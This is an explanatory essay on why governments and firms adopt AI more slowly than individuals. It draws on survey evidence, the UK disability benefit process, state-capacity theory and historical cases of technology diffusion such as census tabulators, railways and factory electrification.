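# Why institutions adopt AI more slowly than individuals, and what the gap does to state capacity

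## What the adoption gap and state capacity mean

The AI adoption gap is the difference in how early or how deeply individuals and institutions use artificial intelligence. People took up chatbots such as ChatGPT within months and have begun to use AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding and filling in a form. Firms have taken longer to build these tools into their work, and governments have generally taken longer still. The gap matters for state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, because many of those decisions reach people through offices that read letters, check claims and answer appeals.

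Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British benefit for people whose long-term illness or disability makes everyday tasks difficult, is one example. A claimant who disagrees with a decision normally has one month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, by telephone or by posting a form, according to DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026). A chatbot can help write the claimant's case in minutes. On the welfare-rights forum rightsnet, a Middlesbrough caseworker who posts as CHAC Adviser described asking ChatGPT what to put in such a letter, and warned against underestimating what it can do.

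The official who opens the letter has less freedom to use AI. Under DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, staff may use AI tools where the work calls for it, but they may not enter personal data, such as an account of someone's illness, without explicit approval from a governance board. The official can therefore ask a chatbot what a regulation means, but needs a board's approval before asking it to summarise the letter.

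### Levels of adoption

People who say that an office "uses AI" may mean any of three things. *Individual adoption* means that a person chooses to use an AI tool, at home or at work. *Organisational adoption* means that an organisation formally provides a tool, pays for it and sets rules for it. *Process redesign*, the deepest level, means that an organisation changes its workflows, roles or rules so that AI does part of the work. Individual adoption at work of tools that the employer has not approved is usually called *shadow use*.

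DWP has moved through several of these states in a short time. In February 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that the department had told staff they "must not attempt to access public AI applications" on official business. Anyone there who used ChatGPT for work after that was a shadow user. The department reversed the ban in May 2025 (Trendall, 2025, *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools*). By then it had run a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside ordinary office software, with 3,549 licences for head-office staff and none for frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. It had also reached organisational adoption, because in April 2025 it made a free version of Copilot, which has no access to the department's data, available to everyone.

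In its evaluation of the trial, DWP (2026) found that most licence holders used Copilot daily or weekly, mainly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and look things up. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, which may well be too high because staff reported their own savings and had either volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. Some users called the tool helpful but not transformative.

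A claimant requests a PIP reconsideration by telephone or by posting the form. The department then reviews the whole case, including the health assessor's report and any new evidence, and may contact the claimant for more information before issuing a decision. DWP's description of this process includes no step for AI. If every official on the reconsideration team used the free Copilot each day to tidy emails, individual adoption would be 100 per cent and the organisation would have adopted AI, but the process would not have been redesigned. Posted forms would still join the same queue, and the claimant might notice no difference.

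A redesigned process might have software sort incoming requests, spot missing evidence and settle the simplest cases. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that some countries already use AI for intake screening, triage, standard letters and even the handling of routine cases. But redesign is slow even where no AI is involved. DWP opened a fully online route for PIP applications in July 2023, and by its March 2026 report the route covered postcodes with about 8 per cent of registrations in England and Wales. (The department had kept it to a few areas on purpose, to evaluate it properly.)

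Some employers adopt AI on terms that leave little room to redesign work. Derbyshire County Council (2026) lets staff use the Copilot it provides but forbids ChatGPT for any council business, even on personal devices, and tells them to use AI to support their work and "not replace it". An office that adopts a new tool but keeps the old process running can also end up with more work. The social court in Duisburg, which hears disputes over benefits in western Germany, introduced electronic files in September 2023. Its staff then had to keep files in duplicate until March 2025, according to its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

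Most surveys measure only the shallower levels of adoption. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) asked public sector workers whether they used AI and whether their organisation had adopted it. In the EU, 65 per cent said they used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. The second figure reflects what staff believe, which may differ from the contracts their employer has signed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that researchers have no agreed measure of workers' use of generative AI. Its survey question records whether a worker uses such a tool, but not how often or how deeply. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, its figures have a correlation of 0.86 with the share of enterprises that report using AI, so industries where many workers use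 AI tend to be industries where many firms do. The two shares can still differ greatly, and neither measures whether processes have been redesigned.

### Which gap

Writers on this subject use the word "gap" for several comparisons, and evidence for one of them often turns up in support of another.

The comparison between individuals and organisations applies in both the public and private sectors. A bank clerk with ChatGPT on a phone but no company licence is in the same position as a teacher with no school licence who does the same. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy claimed in *Power to the people* (2025) that AI had reversed the usual order in which technologies spread, and he put both Google and the United States government on the slower side.

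Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) is about the gap between government and private firms, which is separate from the gap between institutions and individuals. An agency could catch up with firms while both still trailed the public. The paper reports that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, but listings count the specialists an employer hopes to hire, which is at best an indirect sign of use. It also cites surveys in which public-sector professionals report using AI less than most Americans do. Those surveys measure use by individuals, so they are weak evidence on whether agencies have adopted AI more slowly than companies.

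AI adoption also differs between the civilian and military sides of the same government. An April 2025 estimate from Forethought put the US Department of Defense's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 per cent, although the department has historically accounted for a minority of federal spending on information technology. The estimate probably overstates the military's lead in everyday use, because contracts leave out tools that agencies get free or inside software they already license. Still, the military's lead seems hard to dispute, and a government could fall behind in paying benefits while moving ahead in defence.

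The gaps also need different remedies. Buying every civil servant a Copilot licence would narrow the gap in AI adoption between staff and their employers. It would do nothing in itself to narrow the gap between a benefits office and the armed forces, and little to narrow the gap between that office and a firm that had rebuilt its claims handling around AI.

The question of how the adoption gap affects government is recent. In August 2023, Samuel Hammond (not the Lewis Hammond who wrote with Schmitz) argued in *AI and Leviathan*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, that AI's faster spread outside government would weaken liberal states relative to the rest of society. Jennifer Pahlka warned in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that excessive caution could widen the capacity gap between the public and private sectors. Karpathy's post and Forethought's report followed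 in 2025. Hammond compares government with firms and individuals together, a broader comparison than in either of those two works.

### State capacity

Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. She has in mind cases where a legislature passes a law but its intent is only partly realised. The academic literature has more precise definitions, which do not all refer to the same thing.

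The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two meanings of a powerful state. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and put its decisions into practice throughout its territory. A Roman emperor could in principle order almost anyone's death, but had trouble enforcing his will on people far away. A modern democracy cannot lawfully do the first, yet it can tax wages at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. Because the two kinds of power vary independently, he derived four types of state, each an idealisation that real states only approach:

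| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Assyria | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

State capacity, as most people now use the term, is close to infrastructural power. Mann listed techniques that had extended it over the centuries: a central division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. These techniques spread through society at large, so they don't necessarily change the balance of power between a state and its citizens. By the same reasoning, AI would leave that balance roughly unchanged if both adopted it at a similar pace, but the adoption gap is a reason to doubt that they will.

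More infrastructural power also has risks. Mann thought it made despotic power over individuals and marginal minorities more likely, even in democracies, because a state that can enforce more rules tends to make more. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later study of his concepts, raises the possibility that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

Economists have tended to define state capacity more narrowly. Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, in work from 2009 onwards, divided it into *fiscal capacity*, the most revenue a state can raise, and *legal capacity*, how well it can protect property and enforce contracts. In their models, each is a ceiling set by past investment in things like tax offices and courts, though a government may choose to tax below its ceiling. The two usually support each other, because better contract enforcement enlarges the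 market a government can tax, and a government able to tax that market gains more from enlarging it.

A third strand concerns *administrative capacity*, meaning the staff, records and procedures that agencies use to decide cases and deliver services. The PIP reconsideration depends most directly on this part of state capacity, and office AI tools would affect it first.

State capacity is poorly measured. Researchers often use tax revenue as a share of national income to measure fiscal capacity, but revenue measures what a government collected, not what it could have collected, so a country that prefers low taxes looks like one that cannot raise them. National averages also hide how unevenly a state reaches different regions and groups. One measure of administrative capacity is productivity, the output of public services relative to their inputs. Esnaashari and colleagues cite official statistics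 in which British public service productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019. But most public services have no market price, so statisticians have to decide what counts as output.

Even figures from a single office can conflict. At the Duisburg court the average lawsuit took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before, but the stock of open cases grew by 4.4 per cent and the court completed about 8 per cent fewer cases than in 2024. Most of the fall in completed cases accompanied a loss of staff. The court had the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges, down from 31.3, and each completed about 353 cases, down from 360. Whether its capacity rose or fell depends on the measure, and on whether "capacity" refers to the court or to each judge. Anyone who claims that AI strengthens or weakens the state likewise needs to specify what they are measuring.

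### Administrative burden

The measures above describe the office, while *administrative burden* is the cost to people of dealing with government. Schmitz and colleagues divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs, following the public administration scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey (2015).

DWP's research on PIP reconsiderations, which drew on 37 interviews, includes examples of all three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what exists, who qualifies and how the rules work. Some claimants who did not dispute their decision could not recall seeing anything in the letter about how to do so. Compliance costs are the practical work of forms, evidence and deadlines. Claimants complained of long waits and of having to print and post documents. Psychological costs are stress and loss of dignity. Some claimants, particularly those with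 anxiety, found it distressing to register a challenge by telephone and wanted an online option. Others were too worn out to challenge the decision. The sample is too small to show how common each problem is.

AI can reduce each of these burdens, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. People already use chatbots to put regulations into plain language and draft letters. The Duisburg court reports that people without lawyers increasingly use free AI tools to write their submissions, either to overcome a language barrier or because specialist lawyers are scarce. Agents could also track deadlines, send documents and chase replies, sparing people some of the contact they dread. Schmitz and colleagues found little sign of that so far. In almost all of the 84 cases of AI-related strain on public services that they collected, software wrote the text and a person did the rest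 by hand.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, described an experiment with an AI agent in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. He asked it whether his home's council tax band, which sets his local property tax, was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but judged that it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal for about 12p.

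Administrative burdens affect state capacity because they hold down demand. People who would qualify for a benefit or win an appeal give up or never start, and offices set their staffing and budgets around the number who persist. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate such burdens, or even maintain them deliberately, because they suppress take-up. Removing even a small burden can noticeably increase demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

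## How far individual use runs ahead of institutional adoption

Esnaashari and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of an adoption gap in government, because they asked the same workers about their own use of AI and their employer's. They did the fieldwork in March 2025 but didn't publish the survey until November 2026, when the figures were about 20 months old.

In a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries, the questions about individual use covered three kinds of AI: generative AI like ChatGPT, systems that support decisions (in triage, for instance), and "perceptive" AI, which includes facial recognition. In every region, more workers had used generative AI than believed their employer had adopted any.

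| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% | 46 points |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% | 38 points |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% | about 33 points |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% | 19 points |

The two percentages in each row aren't quite comparable, because the individual figure covers only generative AI and includes people who had tried it and stopped, while the organisational figure covers AI of any kind. Counting every kind of AI on both sides would widen the gap in each region by four to nine percentage points.

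The gap was widest in education in the EU, where 86 per cent of roughly 230 respondents had used some form of AI at work and 22 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. It was much smaller in British social welfare and housing, the field closest to the PIP office, where 54 per cent had used AI and 43 per cent reported adoption, though from only about 110 respondents. Across all regions, a sizeable share of workers said their employer was growing more optimistic about AI but had no plan to adopt it.

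Most of this use was clerical. More than 70 per cent of generative AI users wrote emails with it, and in every profession they used it least for work directly with the public.

### How far to trust the sample

Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, in this case about £1.20 for seven minutes. People who sign up for it are probably more at ease with new software than the average nurse or road engineer, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the public workforce. They ran the survey in English everywhere, including Poland and Spain. Respondents' ages also varied by region, with just over half of the South Africans under 30 against 12 per cent of the British, and younger workers in the survey used AI more.

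This bias probably inflates the gap as well as the level of use. A worker who likes trying new tools is more likely to have used ChatGPT, but their employer is not obviously more likely to have bought it.

Other surveys of American public employees give much lower figures. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports a Gallup poll from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43 per cent of public-sector employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The Prolific figure for the United States was 70 per cent about nine months earlier, although use was rising in the meantime. An undated release from the Hoover Institution at Stanford put the share of civil servants using generative AI at one in four, and the share using it weekly at one in six.

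The largest set of responses comes from InnovateUS, a non-profit that trains public servants. It surveyed 106,300 people who were about to start a course between June 2024 and May 2026 (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). It found that 51 per cent had never used generative AI, 14 per cent had tried it privately but never at work, and about a third had used it in their jobs. The trainees volunteered, and people who sign up for an introduction to AI may well be those who know least about it, so this sample could understate use, whereas Prolific's could overstate it. The responses also span two years in which use was growing.

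The share of American public employees who use AI at work could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 70 per cent, depending on the survey. We put more weight on Gallup's 43 per cent than on the Prolific figure. Using Gallup's figure would make the American gap much smaller than 38 points if workers' reports about their employers stayed the same.

In the same quarter, Gallup found that 41 per cent of private-sector employees used AI, slightly fewer than in government. Private-sector employees led only on frequent use (daily or several times a week), by 25 per cent to 21. Makridis notes that the private sector has a smaller share of white-collar jobs, so the comparison favours government. The gap between employers was wider, with 53 per cent of private-sector employees saying their organisation had a clear AI strategy, against 37 per cent in the public sector.

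### The general population and firms

Figures for the general population are less recent than those for firms. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 57 per cent of American adults reported that they or another member of their household had used AI during the previous two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares several surveys, reports that about half the population used generative AI outside work by November 2025. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in May and June 2026 that 55 per cent of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education.

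The standard source on AI use by American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), puts the average over the six latest surveys at 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 per cent for those with one to four.

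The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about business use of AI twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a wording meant to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate jumped. Allen calculates that the rate in manufacturing rose by 159 per cent between the old series and the new one. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison expects little confusion, but figures from before and after that date may not be comparable.

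In 2025, 20 per cent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, ranging from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A newer EU poll, published in October 2026, gives 42 per cent for small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps. However, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that the poll's question also covered "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers organise work and only sometimes use AI. The two figures therefore don't show that AI use doubled in a year. Most of the firms that used these tools called their use limited and experimental.

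Spending records give a higher American figure than the Census Bureau does. More than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to Ramp's index in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it doesn't measure how much anyone uses what a firm has bought.

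### Why the figures disagree

American figures for AI use from a single winter vary widely depending on the measure. Most of the figures below are Allen's, but the employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

| Measure, November 2025 to January 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | Allen |
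| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it for their job every day in the past week | 12% | Allen |
| Labour force at firms whose executives report using large language models | 54% | Allen |
| Labour force at firms whose executives report using any AI | 78% | Allen |

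(Large language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

Some of the spread comes from what the researchers count. A firm-weighted survey gives a bakery with five staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they provide only 27 per cent of jobs, and small firms report less AI use. Weighting by employment therefore raises the figure. It also counts every employee of a large firm as having AI, even if only one department uses it, so Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

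Who answers the surveys, and what they count as AI use, probably matter more than these differences in sampling and weighting, which Allen thinks are probably the main reason the estimates diverge. The Census Bureau's own weighting raises its rate from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between it and the executives' figure. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and others may still take the question to mean substantial use, as the old wording implied. Executives have a wider view of the firm, but may also feel pressure to report that it uses AI.

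Whether individuals are ahead of institutions depends on which figures are compared. The 41 per cent of workers who use generative AI is far above the 18 per cent of firms that use AI, but below the 54 per cent of the labour force whose executives report using large language models. British comparisons have the same problem. ONS compares 55 per cent of workers with 35 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees in June 2026, but its worker figure includes education and self-employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found by ONS's account that 71 per cent of British firms used at least one AI technology.

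We think individuals are ahead of institutions in most places, but the evidence is stronger for government than for large firms. Esnaashari and colleagues asked the same group of people about both individual use and institutional adoption. This avoids comparing a share of people with a share of firms, though staff may not always know what their employer has bought.

Most businesses and individuals that use AI also use it only lightly. ONS found that among British businesses with ten or more employees that use AI, only 10 per cent use it extensively, or three or four per cent of all businesses of that size. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption by American workers as "widespread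 but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do so. Much of the measured gap is therefore between people who occasionally ask a chatbot for help and employers who have not formally provided one.

### What governments count

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases. Forethought reported that civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many in 2024 as in 2023. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* attributes the growth since reporting began partly to real expansion and partly to clearer instructions on what to report. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, and some offices are unsure what belongs in them.

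Even a perfect inventory would not measure the adoption gap, because its entries don't show what share of staff or decisions the AI affects. One entry might be a trial with ten analysts and the next a system that screens every application to a programme. Audits of federal AI use have a similar limitation. One by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, set out to describe current and planned uses of generative AI at selected agencies, but it gives no adoption rate for government as a whole.

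Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that American states have moved quickly on governance and experiments but more slowly on running AI at scale and measuring its effects. A state can therefore have an executive order, an advisory council and several pilots, and still process claims as it did before. Code for America expects that states that want AI agents will start the cycle of preparation and experiment again.

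### Shadow use

Some of the difference between workers' and employers' figures is unapproved, or "shadow", use. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland, in which 21 per cent admitted to using personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally. Three-quarters of the respondents also used approved tools, almost always Microsoft Copilot. Even among those who said their organisation's rules were clear, almost one in five used unapproved tools. One local authority manager said ChatGPT and Claude were better for research and wording. The sample is small, and staff who break the rules may be reluctant to admit it.

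Not all of the 46-point gap in the EU is shadow use. A worker who uses AI when their employer has not adopted it may be breaking a ban, but may also work somewhere with no rule, or have a manager who is happy for staff to use free tools. Many workers don't know which of these applies to them. Among the InnovateUS trainees who did not use generative AI, 19 per cent were unsure whether they were allowed to. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than half of respondents said there was too little guidance, and only 8 per cent of British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, then just over a year old.

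Shadow use makes the gap harder to measure because an organisation can depend on AI without having adopted it. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no training in AI and used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and did not notice that the resulting text played down signs of danger. A survey of employers might well have recorded no AI in that office, although AI had shaped a document that a court would read.

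When an employer buys AI licences, staff who were already drafting emails with ChatGPT become authorised users. The measured gap between individual and institutional adoption shrinks, although their work has barely changed.

Unapproved use of AI by staff probably explains less of the gap between American surveys of firms and individuals than it once did. Allen argues that executives now report such high adoption that unapproved use is unlikely to be a major cause of the gap. This argument applies to private firms, and we are reluctant to extend it to European public bodies, where only a fifth of staff think their employer has adopted AI.

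### Lag and refusal

Most adoption rates do not distinguish between institutions that are slow to adopt AI and those that have decided against it. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week reported that month that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

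These districts are refusing chatbots, at least for now. Chatbots are free and easy to reach, so the districts were not waiting for a budget or a supplier. The bans apply to students, so they don't show whether teachers or payroll offices use AI. In a 2025 survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 83 per cent of the American education workers surveyed had used some form of AI at work.

Lag ends when someone removes the obstacle, for example by paying for licences or training staff, while refusal ends only when the institution changes its mind about whether the use is a good idea. Real cases are often mixed. DWP's ban on public AI tools looked like a refusal in February 2024, but the department reversed it 15 months later, and a moratorium may turn out the same way. Lag can also lead to a ban, if an organisation prohibits tools because it has nobody to assess them. One Scottish Government employee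 told O'Sullivan that most AI platforms were "so blocked that we can't even read about them" to compare costs and options.

Individuals refuse too, sometimes after their employer has adopted AI. Twenty of the 130 Scottish respondents had approved tools and chose not to use them. They rated their trust in AI at 1.7 out of 10 on average, against 4.5 for the whole sample, and 16 thought AI was largely hype or that its risks outweighed its benefits. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 11 per cent of respondents had used AI at work and then stopped. Among the InnovateUS trainees who did not use generative AI, 28 per cent said it did not apply to their role, which may be a milder form of refusal. The 23 per cent who did not know how to use it are a clearer case of lag.

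Counting decisions not to use AI as lag makes institutions look less capable than they are. Extra money or faster procurement would not change the mind of a school district that believes young children should learn to write without a chatbot. But an institution that refuses AI is still affected by other people's use of it. The district's students can still use chatbots at home, and their teachers still have to decide how to judge the homework.

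## How long earlier technologies took to reach people, firms and governments

Karpathy regards individuals' lead over institutions in adopting AI as a break with history. Transformative technologies, he writes, usually start in government or the military, then spread to corporations and finally to individuals, because at first they are scarce and expensive and need expert operators. His examples are electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS. He argues that language models reached individuals first because they were cheap or free, ran on devices people already owned and needed no skill beyond writing a sentence. When he wrote, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, and nobody could pay for a noticeably better version.

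His list mixes several ways of being first. A government can pay for a technology's development, or be the first to buy it or to reorganise its work around it. GPS fits his order well, since the US military paid for the satellites and used them for years before drivers did. Flight fits less well, since the Wright brothers flew at their own expense in 1903 and the US Army bought its first aeroplane from them in 1909. Electricity hardly fits at all. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The early industrial customers were mostly printers and makers of clothing and textiles.

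### Where the state came first

The 1890 United States census supports Karpathy's order. Clerks had needed most of a decade to tabulate the 1880 census by hand, and the population was growing. The Census Office tested rival methods and chose one devised by Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on the previous census. Clerks punched a card for each person, and a machine counted the holes by pushing pins through them to close electric circuits. Railways and other large firms took up the machines in the following years, and Hollerith's company became part of what is now IBM.

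The Social Security Act of 1935 created another huge clerical job. Because pensions depended on past earnings, the government needed a wage record for every covered worker, about 26 million people at the start. It kept these records with punched-card machines and moved to a large computer in the mid-1950s.

Computers themselves followed a similar path. The US Army paid for ENIAC, completed in 1945, to calculate firing tables for artillery. The Census Bureau took the first UNIVAC, a commercially built computer, in 1951, and General Electric bought one for payroll and other office work in 1954. Few individuals could buy a computer of their own until the late 1970s. (Firms were not always behind. J. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, built its own computer and had it running a routine bakery job in 1951.)

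In each case the government had a huge number of similar calculations to do and could afford an expensive, unfamiliar machine. A shopkeeper in 1890 would have had less than a morning's work for a tabulator.

### Where the state came late

Public money also paid for the forerunners of the internet, and the web came out of CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund. But governments fell behind in everyday use. The White House had a website in 1994, a year before Amazon opened its online bookshop, but early government sites mostly published information, while Amazon took orders and payments. HealthCare.gov, where people could buy health insurance, broke down when the US government launched it in October 2013. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions introduced online applications for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, about 30 years after the first popular web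 browser.

The internet therefore followed Karpathy's order in who paid for it, but not in who first used it for ordinary business. Many workers also bought their own smartphones before their employers supported the devices. The reversal he describes is real for AI but probably not unprecedented.

Railways are a different case because private companies built most of the American network and the federal government gained as a user. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, digitised federal staff lists from 1817 to 1905, covering about 304,000 people. They argue that officials in Washington could not watch distant staff, so they hired people they trusted personally, and that the supply of such people limited how far the government could spread. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect customs offices. In the median district, an appraiser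 needed about 148 hours of travel to visit every office and report back, and the railway network of 1890 would have halved that time.

Railways also brought trade, which gives a government more to tax, so comparing counties with and without a line would be misleading. Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties with similar local track and similar access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. For example, Medina and Adams counties in Ohio gained no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved about equally. But in the 1840s, travel time to Washington fell by 20 per cent for Medina and 4 per cent for Adams.

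A fall of one standard deviation in travel time to Washington (on a logarithmic scale) raised the probability that a county had a federal employee by about 10 percentage points. If travel times had stayed at their 1820 levels, 404 fewer of the 2,784 counties would have had a federal employee in the first years of the twentieth century. With market access held constant, travel time to other big cities, such as New York and Chicago, made no difference, which supports the idea that contact with the capital mattered. The effect came mainly from tax bureaus, where corruption is a particular danger. Counties closer to Washington by rail also had lower staff turnover and fewer colleagues who shared a surname, a rough sign of family hiring. Teso explains in Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* that better monitoring meant the government no longer had to rely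 on trust.

An earlier version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* also used the spread of the telegraph, but the 2026 version uses only railways. Both versions cover the civilian executive. The 2026 version leaves out the Post Office because of its size, so "presence" mostly means officials such as customs collectors and land officers. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond cites the research as evidence that monitoring costs help determine how large a government becomes.

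The gain took decades to appear. American railways date from the 1820s, but the share of counties with a federal presence stayed at about 15 per cent until 1859. The need for revenue during the Civil War then also pushed the government to expand, and the estimates above are meant to exclude such nationwide shocks.

### Arrival and depth of use

Comin and Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries (*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, 2010). They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

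Good records of the year in which a country first used a technology are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In their model a technology is a family of production methods, such as successive designs of steamship. The first few methods that a country adopts raise productivity a lot and later ones add less, so use climbs steeply at first and then flattens. In simplified form:

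log of use = a + b × t + c × log(t − T) + adjustments for income

Here t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. The third term grows by about c/(t − T) a year, which is five times as fast ten years after adoption as fifty years after. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that both were the same everywhere. They then found the T that best fitted each country. The constant a reflects, among other things, how heavily a country uses the technology, and is not used to date adoption.

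Comin and Hobijn's 2008 working paper dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. By this measure, Japan started later than Argentina but went on to use the ships more intensively. The dates are rough, and the model fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs from their averages.

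They also found that adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the lag is about 4.3 years shorter. Railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some of this acceleration may come from the data, which end in 2003, because countries that had not adopted a recent technology by then are left out of its average lag. But the trend is almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, for which this matters less. ChatGPT's rapid spread therefore continues an old trend and is, on its own, weak evidence that the order of adoption has reversed.

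Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation in adoption lags, against 18 per cent for differences between countries. This suggests that the type of technology matters more than the type of adopter, though the figures do not directly measure whether ministries or households adopt first.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries had converged in how soon they adopt technologies but diverged in how much they use them afterwards. Their method relies on curves of technology use over time having roughly the same shape in every country. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), explains that late arrival moves a country's curve to the right and light use moves it down. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extends the sample to 31 technologies and finds that the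 average adoption lag is 41 years and that developing economies use adopted technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

Inside an organisation, the same distinction separates providing a tool from redesigning work around it.

### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electrification of American factories the standard example of a long delay between a technology's arrival and its benefits. He was writing in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity, and he drew on Devine's history of factory power.

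A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if most machines were idle, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire plant.

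At first manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. During the 1890s some firms moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A shop could now run while the others stood still, and firms typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving had little effect on a firm's total costs.

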